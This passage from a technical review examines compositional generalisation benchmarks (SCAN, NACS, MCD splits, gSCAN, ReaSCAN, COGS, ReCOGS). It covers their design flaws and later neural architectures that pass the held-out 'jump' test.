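Some action sequences have more than two correct commands, which raises the share of test inputs already seen in training to at least three quarters. Because back-mapping accepts the training command that produces the same actions, a list of training examples could answer all of these inputs without generalising, though it would score zero on SCAN.

The networks evidently did more than look up stored examples. The intact networks scored far above three quarters, but the severed ones scored below it, even though most of these inputs have only one command in the training data and a network that had memorised the pair could have reproduced the command word by word. They seem to have learned instead that "and" and "after" are equally good in general, which is true but doesn't help a network that has no access to which phrase it wrote first.

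The overlap also affects the reversed "turn left" test. That split keeps "turn left" out of combinations in training, but many of the test action sequences also match another command. LTURN LTURN WALK could be "turn left twice and walk", which is a test item, or "walk opposite left", which is in training. Similarly, "turn left and jump" produces the same actions as "jump left". A check of all the pairs of phrases in the grammar shows that 495 of the 1,208 test inputs (41%) also appear as inputs in training. The intact networks with attention scored between 44.1% and 55.9%. Much of that may come from action sequences they had already seen, so they could be much worse at using "turn left" in new combinations than the scores suggest.

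The "jump" and length splits don't have this flaw. A command that produces JUMP together with other actions has to contain "jump", so all its synonyms are test items too. Commands that produce the same actions also produce the same number of actions, so they fall on the same side of the length split.

### Ambiguity or a lack of composition

Low scores on NACS have at least two possible causes. A network may fail to recombine what it knows, or it may recombine it correctly but confuse two valid answers. The severed networks get at most 61.1% right even with familiar verbs, so a lack of composition alone can't explain their low scores on the harder splits. For example, the severed GRU reaches 10.9% after 32 added "jump" commands, but its ceiling is only about 51%.

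Ambiguity is a weaker explanation for the intact networks' trouble with "jump", because they handle ambiguity almost perfectly on the random split, even in long sequences where they have to tell eight repetitions from twelve. Their trouble must then involve the new word in some way. Ambiguity can still make that word slower to learn, because each added example shows only one of several correct commands. For example, pairing JUMP WALK with "jump and walk" doesn't show a network that "walk after jump" is also correct. The experiments don't separate this effect from a failure to treat "jump" as a verb.

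SCAN doesn't have this problem, which is a reason to keep it. Bastings and colleagues recommend measuring future progress with NACS, "or perhaps a combination of SCAN and NACS". The combination seems better, because a network that did well on "jump" in both directions would have shown that it can use a new verb when there is only one correct answer and keep its output consistent when there are several.

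### Later experiments on NACS

NACS never became as common a benchmark as SCAN, and some papers discuss it without testing anything on it. Valvoda and colleagues, for example, describe it as the inverse of SCAN, with WALK WALK mapped to "walk twice". They argue that a subsequential transducer can encode NACS because the dataset is finite, but warn that the inverse of such a transducer is generally not deterministic. That warning applies to NACS, because WALK WALK can also be correctly translated as "walk and walk" or "walk after walk". A subsequential transducer, as they define it, gives each input only one output, so it can solve NACS only if someone first picks one command for each action sequence.

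Andreas (2019), in *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation*, did use it. His method creates extra training examples by swapping fragments that occur in the same surroundings. "Jump", "walk", "run" and "look" all occur as complete commands, so the method treats them as interchangeable and replaces "walk" with "jump" in some longer commands. This added 395 examples to the original 12,620 in SCAN's "jump" split. Andreas then trained an LSTM with attention on the enlarged set to translate in both directions, and averaged the results over ten runs. He also tested a split in which "around" and "right" never occur together in training.

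| Test | Without added examples | With added examples |
|---|---|---|
| "Jump", SCAN | 0% | 87% |
| "Jump", NACS | 0% | 67% |
| "Around right", SCAN | 0% | 82% |
| "Around right", NACS | 0% | 82% |

The reversed task is again harder on "jump", but accuracy is the same in both directions on "around right". So how much harder NACS is than SCAN depends on the test, and ambiguity alone doesn't prevent a network from doing as well on NACS as on SCAN. Andreas reports sequence-match accuracy without saying how he treated alternative commands. He presumably counted them as correct, because otherwise no network could score much above 50% on either reversed test.

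Andreas's program infers that "jump" is a verb before the network sees any data, so these results don't mean that the LSTM learned to handle "jump" from a single example. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* objects that methods of this kind put combined "jump" commands into the training set, and that a network which succeeds afterwards can't count as generalising compositionally. Andreas traces the success to three training examples, the ones for "walk", "run" and "look" on their own. Without them, his program would produce no new "jump" commands and accuracy would drop to zero.

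In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) compared several datasets that test compositional generalisation, including NACS. Their models included T5 and BART, two transformers pretrained on large amounts of text, as well as LSTMs and a transformer trained from scratch. The table shows some of the models' scores in per cent.

| Model | NACS, random | NACS, "jump" | NACS, length | SCAN, "jump" |
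|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM (one direction) | 100.0 | 0.1 | 12.7 | 0.4 |
| Transformer from scratch | 100.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| BART | 100.0 | 67.6 | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| T5 | 94.6 | 95.8 | 14.3 | 95.0 |

These may not be scores on the reversed task. If they are, T5 has come close to solving a test on which the recurrent networks of 2018 got nothing right. Sun and colleagues describe their measure as an exact match with the listed answer, apart from differences in spacing. As with Andreas's scores, an exact match would limit any network to about 50% on the reversed "jump" test, so 95.8% would be impossible. Either they accepted alternative commands without mentioning it, or their models translated commands into actions, as in ordinary SCAN. Their printed example of NACS has the command as input and the actions as output, which suggests the second explanation. But BART scored 0.4% on SCAN's "jump"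 test and 67.6% on the one labelled NACS, which would be odd if the two tasks were the same.

Sun and colleagues also measured how similarly SCAN and NACS rank the models, using a rank correlation that equals 1 when the orders agree completely. The correlation was surprisingly low on every split except length, where it reached 0.73. They suspect that the two length splits agree because both are so hard that many models fail them. The low agreement on the other splits supports using SCAN and NACS together if the task was truly reversed, because each would then provide information that the other lacks. If the task wasn't reversed, it would mean that the rankings are unstable even between two copies of one task.

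## Other datasets and splits built to close the gap

NACS changed the task but kept SCAN's splits, so a table of 102 phrases still solves its random split. Later researchers split the commands differently or replaced the language. Standard networks failed most of the new tests, but two of the new datasets had flaws. Networks could ignore word order in gSCAN, and details of the output format lowered scores on COGS.

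### Familiar words in new arrangements

In the "jump" test, a network must work out what kind of word "jump" is before it can use it in new combinations. In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) argued that this tests how quickly a network learns new words more than whether it can compose them. They therefore used SCAN's commands to build tests in which every word is familiar and only the arrangement is new.

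Each test holds out all commands that contain a certain expression. One holds out "jump around right" but keeps similar commands, such as "run around right", in training. The other three each hold out a pattern for all four verbs (*u* in the table). Loula and colleagues used the LSTM without attention that had done best overall in the original experiments, and ran it five times on each test.

| Held-out expression | Test items | Accuracy |
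|---|---|---|
| jump around right | 1,173 | 98.43 ± 0.54% |
| *u* right | 4,476 | 23.49 ± 8.09% |
| *u* opposite right | 4,476 | 47.62 ± 17.72% |
| *u* around right | 4,476 | 2.46 ± 2.68% |

Every command in these four tests contains a phrase that never occurs in training, so the phrase table would score zero on all of them. The network's 98.43% on "jump around right" is therefore good evidence that it had learned something smaller than whole phrases, probably a pattern with a gap for the verb. That pattern is also an easy way to pass the first test. When no verb fills the gap in training, as in the last row, the network almost always fails.

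Length doesn't explain the failures, since the network got most commands like "run right" wrong even though they are shorter than most training commands. The errors are also odd, in that the network carried out "jump right after walk around right" correctly but replaced one of the four right turns with a left turn when given "walk around right" on its own.

Loula and colleagues then added commands with "around right" and a single verb to the last training set and tested on "jump around right". Accuracy rose to about 70% with 64 of these commands and to nearly 100% with all of the roughly 1,100. They took this gradual rise as a sign that the network was collecting evidence about particular cases instead of working out a rule. But Keysers, Schärli and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) with an LSTM with attention and two kinds of transformer,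 and all three reached 100% after one added example. The slow rise seems specific to the network that Loula and colleagues used.

The tests also may not separate composition from word learning as cleanly as intended. Loula and colleagues removed commands such as "turn around right" from both training and test because this raised accuracy, so "around" occurs in the last training set only before "left". The data fit a rule that "around" always means turning left, and a learner can reject that rule only by noticing that "left" and "right" behave alike everywhere else. The "jump" test requires the same kind of analogy between "jump" and "walk".

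A program can also supply the analogy in advance, as Andreas's data augmentation did for "around right". All four tests keep SCAN's outputs, so an ideal severed network could solve them all.

### Splits with high compound divergence

Loula and colleagues chose by hand which expressions to hold out. Keysers and colleagues wanted a general measure of how new a test set's combinations are, so that a program could search for the hardest split. They call the single elements atoms and the combinations compounds. In SCAN, the atoms are the rules that generate a command and its actions (38 in their version), and a compound is a group of rules that apply together, such as "twice" applied to a phrase with "around".

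Let pₖ be the share of element *k* in the training set and qₖ its share in the test set. The two measures are

atom divergence = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.5 · qₖ^0.5

compound divergence = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^0.1 · qₖ^0.9

Both measures are 0 when the shares are identical in training and test, and 1 when the two sets have nothing in common. Their exponents differ because they serve different purposes. Atoms should be about equally common in training and test, so the atom measure weights the two sets equally. For compounds, whether training contains a compound matters much more than how often it appears there.

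Suppose, for example, that the test set has two compounds, A with a share of 10% and B with 90%. If the training set reverses these shares, the compound divergence is only 0.15, although B is nine times rarer than in the test set. If B is missing from training, the divergence is 0.87. With the exponents used for atoms, the same two cases give 0.40 and 0.68.

Keysers and colleagues also give less weight to a compound that nearly always occurs inside the same larger one, because counting both would count the same thing twice.

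To build a split, their program starts with empty training and test sets and adds examples to them in turn. At each step it picks the example that keeps both divergences closest to their targets, and it sometimes removes an example to escape a dead end. For the hardest splits, it maximises the compound divergence while keeping the atom divergence at 0.02 or below. Keysers and colleagues made three such splits of SCAN (MCD1 to MCD3, for "maximum compound divergence"), each with about 8,000 training and 1,000 test commands.

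| Split | Atom divergence | Compound divergence | Test patterns also in training | Average output length, training ÷ test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.047 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Length | 0.034 | 0.437 | 100% | 0.37 |
| MCD1 | 0.015 | 0.736 | 36% | 0.70 |
| MCD2 | 0.020 | 0.734 | 1% | 0.76 |
| MCD3 | 0.014 | 0.735 | 1% | 0.63 |

Two commands count as having the same pattern if they differ only in their verbs or in the choice between "left" and "right", "around" and "opposite", or "twice" and "thrice". On the random split, every test command has a pattern that appears in training. On MCD2 and MCD3, almost none do, so a network can't score well just by substituting words into patterns from training.

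Keysers and colleagues also made splits with divergences between the two extremes. On SCAN, the accuracy of all three of their networks stayed close to 100% up to a compound divergence of about 0.2, then fell as the divergence rose. On the three MCD splits, the LSTM with attention averaged 6.1% and the two transformers 1.1% and 1.2%, whereas all three networks scored at least 99.9% on a random split of the same size. Sun and colleagues later published separate scores for each split, including scores for the pretrained transformer T5.

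| Network | MCD1 | MCD2 | MCD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, one direction | 5.9 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
| LSTM, both directions | 12.2 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| Transformer from scratch | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| T5 | 24.6 | 34.1 | 11.1 |

T5 scored three times as high on MCD2 as on MCD3, although the two splits have nearly the same compound divergence. This measure adds up many kinds of novelty, so two splits with the same total can hold out quite different things. Test outputs are also longer than training outputs on all three MCD splits, so models may fail partly because of their known difficulty with longer outputs.

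Keysers and colleagues tested how length affected accuracy on a second dataset, CFQ, which pairs 239,357 English questions about films and people with database queries. Compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length accounted for only 11% to 22%. *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing* (2020) likewise recommends the MCD splits, because SCAN's older splits make it hard to evaluate compositional generalisation unambiguously.

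A split with higher compound divergence is not always harder. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* reports an experiment on 24 variants of SCAN, which added different numbers of invented verbs to the training data and tested on "jump". Accuracy rose with compound divergence (a correlation of 0.94), whereas Keysers and colleagues had found a strong negative relationship. Atom divergence also rose, which should have made the test even harder, so the extra verbs evidently helped more than the divergence hurt. Compound divergence measures the distance between training and test data, but not whether the training data give a network a reason to treat "jump" as a verb.

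The MCD splits also leave SCAN's outputs as they were, so they can't reveal whether a network needs access to its earlier outputs.

### gSCAN and its grid world

In SCAN, "walk left" always means LTURN WALK, so a network can treat the task as replacing one string with another. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020) prevented this in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding* by making the correct actions depend on a scene. Their dataset, gSCAN (grounded SCAN), places an agent on a grid with objects that come in four colours, three shapes and four sizes. The correct actions for "walk to the small red circle" depend on where the agent and the circles are, and the same circle can be the small one in one scene and the big one in another.

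Adverbs change how the agent moves. To walk "cautiously", for example, it must look left and right before crossing each grid line. Large objects are heavy, so the agent must push or pull them twice to move them one cell.

The standard network in this experiment used an LSTM to process the command and a convolutional network, a common design for images, to process the grid. It was trained on more than 300,000 examples and then tested on several sets, each of which was new in one systematic way. The table gives exact-match accuracy over three runs.

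| What is new in the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 97.7 ± 0.2% |
| The expression "yellow square" | 55.0 ± 39.4% |
| Red squares as targets | 23.5 ± 21.8% |
| Targets to the south-west | 0.0 ± 0.0% |
| A circle of size 2 as the "small" circle | 35.0 ± 2.4% |
| Pushing a heavy square seen only with "pull" | 92.5 ± 6.8% |
| "Cautiously", after one example | 0.0 ± 0.0% |
| "Pull" together with "while spinning" | 22.7 ± 4.6% |

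The agent scored zero for the south-west even though it could locate the target. It reached the right row or column in 63% of cases. It usually walked all the way west or south and then failed to turn, although its attention was on the correct cell.

Some of the middling scores are probably luck. Ruis and colleagues point out that when a command names a colour as well as "small", the scene contains exactly two circles of that colour, so a network that ignores "small" picks the right one half of the time. Their network got 53% of these commands right. Similarly, with red squares, the network scored 52.9% when the command said only "square", which left two objects to choose from, but 8.5% when it said "red square", where guessing would have given 16.7%.

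### What gSCAN lets a network ignore

A year later, *ReaSCAN* (Wu, Kreiss and colleagues, 2021) identified a more basic flaw in gSCAN. Every gSCAN command consists of a verb, a description of one object and sometimes an adverb. If the words of "walk to the red square cautiously" are shuffled, they can still be put together in only one way, so a network could ignore word order without losing any information. SCAN does not have this flaw, because shuffling "walk twice and jump thrice" makes it impossible to tell which action to do three times.

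Wu and colleagues also checked how much of each description the agent needs to identify the target. The "yellow square" test is meant to require combining a familiar colour with a familiar shape, but both words are necessary in only 62.7% of its items. In 25.2%, the colour alone is enough, because nothing else in the scene is yellow. The shape alone is enough in 10.6%, and either word alone is enough in 1.4%. For red squares, both words are necessary in 62.5% of items. A network that used only one of the two words could therefore pass a good part of the test without combining them.

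Rearranging the other objects in a scene, or changing their colours and shapes, often doesn't affect the correct actions either, as long as the description still fits only one object.

This case resembles the 2018 finding about SCAN, but the evidence differs. Bastings and colleagues trained severed networks and measured a perfect score. Wu and colleagues argue from the design of the gSCAN commands that word order is unnecessary in principle, but all the networks whose scores they report read the words in order. Training a network on scrambled gSCAN commands would be the direct counterpart of training a severed network on SCAN.

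Their own dataset, ReaSCAN, makes the structure of the command matter by adding relative clauses. The agent may have to find an object in the same column as a blue cylinder and in the same row as a small red circle. Exchanging "blue" and "red" now changes the target. The program that builds the scenes also adds objects that the network could wrongly choose if it misread an attribute, swapped two descriptions or ignored a clause.

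These extra objects were essential to the test's difficulty. With them, an adapted version of the gSCAN network scored 52.8% on commands with two relative clauses. With random objects instead, the score rose to 89.8%, not far below the 93.6% for commands without any relative clause. A network can evidently handle complicated commands when it can find the target without understanding every part of them.

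The next table compares this network with a graph network, which represents the relations between objects explicitly and had the best results on gSCAN at the time. Both networks trained on all types of command.

| What is new in the test | gSCAN network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 79.0% | 99.0% |
| The expression "yellow square" | 50.4% | 92.3% |
| Red squares as targets | 14.7% | 42.1% |
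| A new pair of relations | 39.4% | 52.8% |
| A third relative clause | 49.7% | 57.0% |
| A relative clause inside another | 25.7% | 22.1% |

ReaSCAN still contains simple commands like those in gSCAN, where word order doesn't matter. When the program can't construct a misleading object for a scene, it uses random ones instead. The low scores for nested clauses should also be read cautiously. *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose* (Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal, 2022) shows that a ReaSCAN split for deeper nesting is unfair, and that transformers do generalise to deeper structures on a corrected version. The paper's simple transformer also beat the specialised designs on ReaSCAN, so the graph network's advantage is weak evidence about which architecture the task requires.

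### COGS and the trouble with English sentences

SCAN and its offshoots cover so little grammar that a network could handle all of it and still be lost in English. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved to a larger fragment of the language. Their networks translate sentences into logical formulas, so "A cat smiled" becomes

cat(x_1) AND smile.agent(x_2, x_1)

Here x_1 is the cat, x_2 is the event of smiling, and the numbers are the positions of "cat" and "smiled" in the sentence, counting from zero.

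COGS has 24,155 training examples and a generalisation test with 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of novelty. Kim and Linzen chose the 21 kinds by linguistic criteria. They objected to compound divergence because it can produce splits that don't correspond to any principled difference in language, and because it only makes combinations rarer in training. In COGS, the tested combinations never occur in training.

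Eighteen of the kinds are lexical, meaning that a word appears in a new place. For instance, "hedgehog" is only a subject in training and becomes an object in the test. The other three are structural. Two nest clauses or phrases more deeply than in training, and one moves a phrase such as "the cake on the table" from object to subject.

Transformers and LSTMs got between 96% and 99% of ordinary test sentences right, but averaged between 16% and 35% on the generalisation test. They scored zero or close to it on the structural kinds of generalisation.

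Because COGS mixes lexical and structural tests, a model can get a good overall score without passing the structural ones. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) observes that lexical generalisation in COGS comes down to filling fixed templates, much like filling the verb slot in "*u* around right". A network that did this perfectly and failed every structural test would score 18/21, or about 86%. The improved transformer of Csordás and colleagues, which reached 81%, came close to this pattern. According to a comparison in *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023), it got 95% of the lexical items right and none of the structural ones.

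### How the output format lowered the scores

*ReCOGS* shares two authors with *ReaSCAN*, Zhengxuan Wu and Christopher Potts, but it investigates the opposite error, in which a benchmark underestimates what a network can do. COGS is meant to test whether a network understands a sentence, but it marks an answer wrong unless the formula matches the expected one symbol for symbol. Wu and colleagues suspected that some of the symbols were causing failures unrelated to meaning.

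Their first experiment removed the "x" and the underscore from every variable, so that x_3 became 3. This doesn't change the meaning, but it raised a transformer's accuracy on some lexical tests. In one, the name "Paula" appears in training only as a single word and in the test as an object, rather like "jump" in SCAN. Accuracy on this test rose from 62.4% to 81.1%. For names seen only as subjects in training and then tested as objects, it rose from 74.4% to 91.9%.

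Wu and colleagues explain this by how often different tokens follow a comma in the training formulas. "x" does so 44,846 times, while "Emma", the most common name, does so 4,279 times. A decoder can learn to write "x" after a comma, and it then has trouble writing "Paula" there. Bastings and colleagues had expected strong decoders to pick up this kind of accidental output pattern in SCAN.

The tests of deeper nesting have a different problem, which is that deeply nested sentences are also long. Because the variables are numbered by position, long sentences need numbers that never occur in training. Wu and colleagues joined existing training examples together and renumbered the variables, which gave the networks long sequences and high numbers but no deeper nesting. With up to 3,072 of these examples added to the training data, both an LSTM and a transformer far surpassed the best published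 results on the nesting tests.

Kim and Linzen had considered the unfamiliar numbers and found them a minor factor. Only 0.5% of the errors on deep nesting had the right structure but the wrong numbers, while in 90.3% the network stopped too early. The two findings are compatible, because joined examples also train a network to produce longer outputs. The experiment with joined examples doesn't separate the effect of seeing more numbers from that of practising longer outputs, but it makes it unlikely that nesting itself was the main obstacle.

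### Participial phrases and the 2026 re-examination

The hardest test in COGS put phrases like "on the table" in the subject. Published scores on it were zero for every network that Wu and colleagues compared. They again suspected that the numbering of variables was the cause. In training, such phrases occur only in objects, late in the sentence, so their variables always have fairly high numbers, whereas a phrase in the subject needs low ones.

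They tried to break this link by changing the training data in several ways. They moved some objects to the front of the sentence, inserted "um" in places, or added participial phrases, as in "A leaf painting the spaceship froze". The table shows accuracy on the subject test in per cent.

| Training data | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Original COGS | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Objects moved to the front | 8.1 | 18.6 |
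| Objects moved to the front, "um" inserted | 8.7 | 20.5 |
| Participial phrases with their own label | 54.9 | 24.7 |
| Participial phrases with the label of "on" and "in" | 88.7 | 82.7 |

Wu and colleagues concluded that the numbering of variables was mostly to blame. In 2026, *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* re-examined the participial phrases that Wu's team had added to both subjects and objects, and offered a different explanation. If the numbering were the obstacle, adding phrases to subjects alone should be enough, since only those supply the missing low numbers.

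A transformer scored 32.0% on the subject test (the counterpart of the 24.7% above) when participial phrases appeared in both positions with a label of their own, but only 0.2% when the same phrases appeared only in subjects. The first score varied widely between runs, with a spread of 17.6 points, while the second hardly varied. The network apparently had to be trained on participial phrases in the same position as phrases with "on" before it could treat the two as the same kind of thing.

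The last row of the table has a simpler explanation. When "painting" shares a label with "on" and "in", it is effectively another preposition, so the training data do contain such phrases in subjects. The network only has to substitute one word for another. The result here was almost the same whether the phrases also occurred in objects (83.8%) or not (81.8%).

The 2026 researchers tested their explanation by adding more ways of building a noun phrase, using a somewhat different output format. The transformer's accuracy started at 1.7%. Adding participial phrases to subjects raised it to 6.2%, so the surface details matter a little, and adding them to objects raised it to 16.8%. Adding adjectives, relative clauses and plurals raised it to 69.3%. New verb tenses, which don't affect noun phrases, added only 4 points, well within the spread between runs. Two invented constructions brought accuracy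 to 92.4%. Adding 60% more sentences of the old kinds had no effect.

The zero scores on COGS were misleading, but fixing the format accounts for only part of the improvement. The networks also had too little evidence about which phrases belong together, much as they did with "jump".

### ReCOGS and the return of output dependencies

ReCOGS, the revised dataset, drops the redundant symbols and includes joined examples, fronted objects and inserted "um"s. It also replaces the position numbers with random ones. In one of the five versions of "A zebra needed to walk", the zebra is 47 and the walking is 48. A program accepts any formula that matches the correct one after a consistent renaming, regardless of the order of its parts. Accepting these equivalent formulas serves the same purpose as back-mapping in NACS.

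Networks still score close to 100% on familiar kinds of sentence in ReCOGS. On phrases in subjects, the LSTM averages 13.4% and the transformer 4.5%, both low but no longer zero. Overall, ReCOGS is harder than COGS. When Wu and colleagues restored the position numbers, accuracy rose significantly for both networks. The old numbering had therefore also made parts of COGS too easy, because the formula followed the word order, which a network could use as a guide.

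They also reject an earlier attempt to simplify COGS by removing all variables. In that format, "A zebra needs to walk" becomes a statement that a zebra needs a zebra to walk, with nothing to show that it is the same animal. Models score much better on this format partly because they no longer have to mark when two mentions refer to the same thing, which is difficult.

In SCAN, gSCAN and COGS, the training data give each input a single correct output. ReCOGS uses random numbers, so the zebra's number can vary. That number appears three times in the formula, and the second and third occurrences must match the first, so a severed network faces the same difficulty as on NACS.

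## How later networks came to pass the held-out-word test

The best recurrent network in the 2018 experiments got 12.5% of the "jump" test right. By the end of 2020, networks of other designs had scored 69%, 80%, 99% and 100% on it, and later researchers got large gains from standard networks by changing the training data. The obstacle in 2018 was that nothing in the training set showed that "jump" was a verb, so each later success raises the question of whether the network learned this or its designers supplied it.

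### A convolutional network that gets two thirds right

In *CNNs found to jump around more skillfully than RNNs*, Dessì and Baroni (2019) trained a convolutional network, which carries no state from one token to the next. Each layer combines a small window of neighbouring tokens, and stacking six or more layers lets information travel across the whole command. As in the recurrent networks, attention connects the decoder to the encoder.

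The network scored 100.0% on the random split and averaged 69.2% on "jump" over five runs, with a standard deviation of 8.2. On the test that holds out "around right" for all verbs, it averaged 56.7%, compared with 2.5% for the LSTM of Loula and colleagues. It was nearly perfect on "turn left". It scored close to zero on the length split because it learns a separate code for each position in a sequence and is not trained on positions beyond the longest training example.

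These figures slightly overstate the network's performance, since each comes from the best of about 2,500 combinations of settings. The single combination that did best across the tests still averaged 60.7% on "jump".

The errors of Dessì and Baroni's network didn't cluster in commands with particular words. The researchers had first suspected that it fell short of 100% because it had learned only some of SCAN's rules, perhaps the rule for "twice" but not the one for "thrice", and in that case the errors should have clustered. The network carried out "jump left after walk" correctly but left out the jump in "jump left after run". It carried out "run around right" correctly but stopped too early on "walk around right". "Walk" and "run" are interchangeable in SCAN's grammar, so a network that had learned the rules would get both commands in each pair right. A table of whole phrases would get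 both wrong, because "jump left" and "run around right" never occur in training.

*Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) calls this a "surprising middle ground" and takes it as a sign that networks can handle many new combinations without being compositional. That seems right for this network. Its training data didn't label "jump" as a verb, and it usually handled the word as one anyway, but it had no rule that held from one command to the next.

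Dessì and Baroni investigated whether the width of the window was the cause. They expected a wide window to help the network learn templates, and the widest setting did best on "jump", though the trend was uneven. On "around right", the best results came from a decoder with a window of one, which can use only the last action it wrote. They had no explanation for this. The result fits Bastings and colleagues' expectation that a decoder with less access to its own output generalises better, but by that reasoning the same setting should have helped on "jump" too.

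The decoder's access to each input word's own vector may matter more. The attention mechanism passes on this vector, which is the same in every command, along with the encoder's state at that word. This gives the decoder a fairly direct route from "jump" to JUMP, which the 2018 networks lacked. Dessì and Baroni did not test what this route contributes, but other researchers built whole models around it.

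### Keeping word meaning apart from word order

Russin and colleagues split the encoder into two streams. One stream gives each word a vector that doesn't depend on the rest of the command:

mⱼ = W xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the *j*th word and W is a matrix of learned weights. The other stream is a recurrent network that reads the command in both directions. It gives each word a second vector, hⱼ, made from the states just before and just after the word, so hⱼ describes the word's context but not the word itself.

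The decoder uses the second stream only to direct its attention. With the attention weights αᵢⱼ, it then chooses the action from the first stream alone:

dᵢ = αᵢ₁m₁ + αᵢ₂m₂ + … + αᵢₙmₙ

In "jump twice", "jump" has the same surroundings as "walk" in "walk twice", so the attention mechanism can't distinguish the two verbs at that position. If the network has learned to attend to the verb twice in "walk twice", it is likely to do the same in "jump twice", producing JUMP each time.

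The separation isn't complete, though, because the vector for "twice" includes information the recurrent network carried over from "jump". If that information is unusual, it can still misdirect the attention. This may be one reason why the network's results varied so much between runs.

Russin and colleagues checked whether the separation caused the gain. They let a recurrent network compute the word-meaning vectors as well, so mⱼ could depend on the other words, and accuracy on "jump" fell to 42.3%. The five runs had a standard deviation of 32.7 points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. When they kept the word-meaning vectors separate but let the second stream also influence the choice of action, accuracy stayed high, at 88.7%. They suspect the network mostly ignored the extra information because the direct route was easier to learn.

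### One action for each word

The direct route works so well because, in SCAN, every action in a correct output can be traced to a single word of the command. Six of the thirteen words have an action of their own: the four verbs, plus "left" (LTURN) and "right" (RTURN). The other seven only determine the order of the actions and how often they occur.

| Step | "walk opposite left twice" | "jump opposite left twice" |
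|---|---|---|
| 1 | left → LTURN | left → LTURN |
| 2 | left → LTURN | left → LTURN |
| 3 | walk → WALK | jump → JUMP |
| 4 | left → LTURN | left → LTURN |
| 5 | left → LTURN | left → LTURN |
| 6 | walk → WALK | jump → JUMP |

A network with a fixed link from each word to an action learns "jump → JUMP" from the one-word command, where there is no other word to attend to. For the combined commands, it only has to attend to the right words in the right order, which it has learned from thousands of examples with the other verbs. The link thus prevents the 2018 problem, in which a decoder could learn to write JUMP and nothing else whenever the command contained "jump".

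Tan, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive Top-Down Production for Sentence Generation with Latent Trees*, measured the effect of adding this link to a new kind of decoder. Their decoder repeatedly splits a single vector to form a tree, and each leaf produces one action. Once the tree is fixed, the probability of each action doesn't depend on the other actions, so this decoder also works without reading its own output.

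The table shows accuracy in per cent, with standard deviations. Ordered Memory is an encoder designed to pick up nested structure. The last two rows show earlier models, which Tan and colleagues list for comparison.

| Model | Word-to-action link | "Jump" | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered Memory, tree decoder | no | 0.1 ± 0.2 | 40.3 ± 22.5 |
| Ordered Memory, tree decoder | yes | 80.1 ± 17.3 | 44.7 ± 33.5 |
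| Two-way recurrent encoder, tree decoder | yes | 56.5 ± 15.8 | 19.8 ± 0.0 |
| Ordered Memory, sequential decoder | yes | 3.5 ± 8.1 | 20.9 ± 3.1 |
| Russin and colleagues | yes | 78.4 ± 27.4 | 15.2 ± 0.7 |
| *Compositional Generalization for Primitive Substitutions* | yes | 98.8 ± 1.4 | 20.3 ± 1.1 |

The first two rows describe the same network without and with the link, which accounts for nearly all of the success. The link is not enough on its own, however, since the network in the fourth row has it and scores 3.5%, less than a phrase table would get. Mapping "jump" to JUMP doesn't help if the attention mechanism can't handle an unfamiliar word, and whether it can depends on the rest of the design.

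These networks learned the order of the actions from data, which is a real part of the task. But their designers built in the assumption that a word contributes the same thing wherever it stands, and this suits SCAN unusually well. Such a link between words and actions would help much less in NACS, where the network has to turn JUMP JUMP into "jump twice", because no single action in the input corresponds to "twice".

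The length column shows that the link helps little beyond new verbs. The tree decoder with the link and the Ordered Memory encoder scored 19.8% in five of its ten runs, and the version with the recurrent encoder averaged 19.8% with no spread. A network that can only join familiar phrases can score no higher, because the rest of the test requires unfamiliar phrases such as "jump around left thrice". Tan and colleagues suspect that the failed runs had learned no meaningful concept of "thrice", which is consistent with this limit. However, two of the ten runs with the Ordered Memory encoder scored above 99%, so the same network trained on the same data sometimes learns the general solution.

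### A network that operates a stack machine

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2020) scored 100% on the random, length, "jump" and "around right" splits in all five runs in *Compositional Generalization via Neural-Symbolic Stack Machines*. Their neural network writes instructions for a small conventional program rather than writing the actions directly. The program keeps intermediate results on a stack and in a memory.

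The program can carry out seven instructions. One reads the next word, and another replaces the top of the stack with actions. Two open and close a level of the stack, so that the program can finish one part of a command before returning to the rest. Two more join stored sequences, and the last ends the run. For "jump twice", the network has the program turn "jump" into JUMP and store it. When the program reaches "twice", the network calls a joining instruction with the stored item listed twice. The instruction works the same way for JUMP as for a sequence of eight actions, because it refers to the item by its storage location, not its contents. This call is SCAN's rule for "*x* twice", with the storage location as *x*.

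The training data contain only commands and actions, so the network has to discover the instructions. Chen and colleagues search for a series of instructions that gives the right output for each command, starting with the shortest commands and moving on to longer ones. The network can always get the right output by reading the whole command and then producing all the actions in a single step, like an ordinary sequence-to-sequence network, but this solution is useless. To avoid it, the search gives priority to solutions that build the output from parts.

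The network also learns categories of words. If two commands need the same series of instructions, the training procedure puts the words at matching positions into the same category. "Walk" and "jump" on their own need the same series, since each is one word that yields one action. After the one-word commands, the system has therefore grouped the four verbs together, which nothing led the 2018 networks to do. From then on, it tends to use the same instructions for all four.

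Without the categories, two of five runs still scored 100%, but the other three dropped to about 20%, mainly because of commands with "around" and "thrice". Those runs had the right rule for each word but applied the rules in the wrong order. In "jump around right thrice", they could treat "right thrice" as a unit, producing three right turns, then add the jump and repeat the result four times. This gives 16 actions instead of the correct 24. No training command on the length split contains this pattern, so the mistake doesn't increase the training error.

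The whole system composes by any reasonable standard, and any errors it makes are errors about rules. But the network learned only part of this ability, which was matching each word to its instruction. The ability to copy something regardless of its contents was built into the program, and the idea that words used alike belong together was built into the training procedure.

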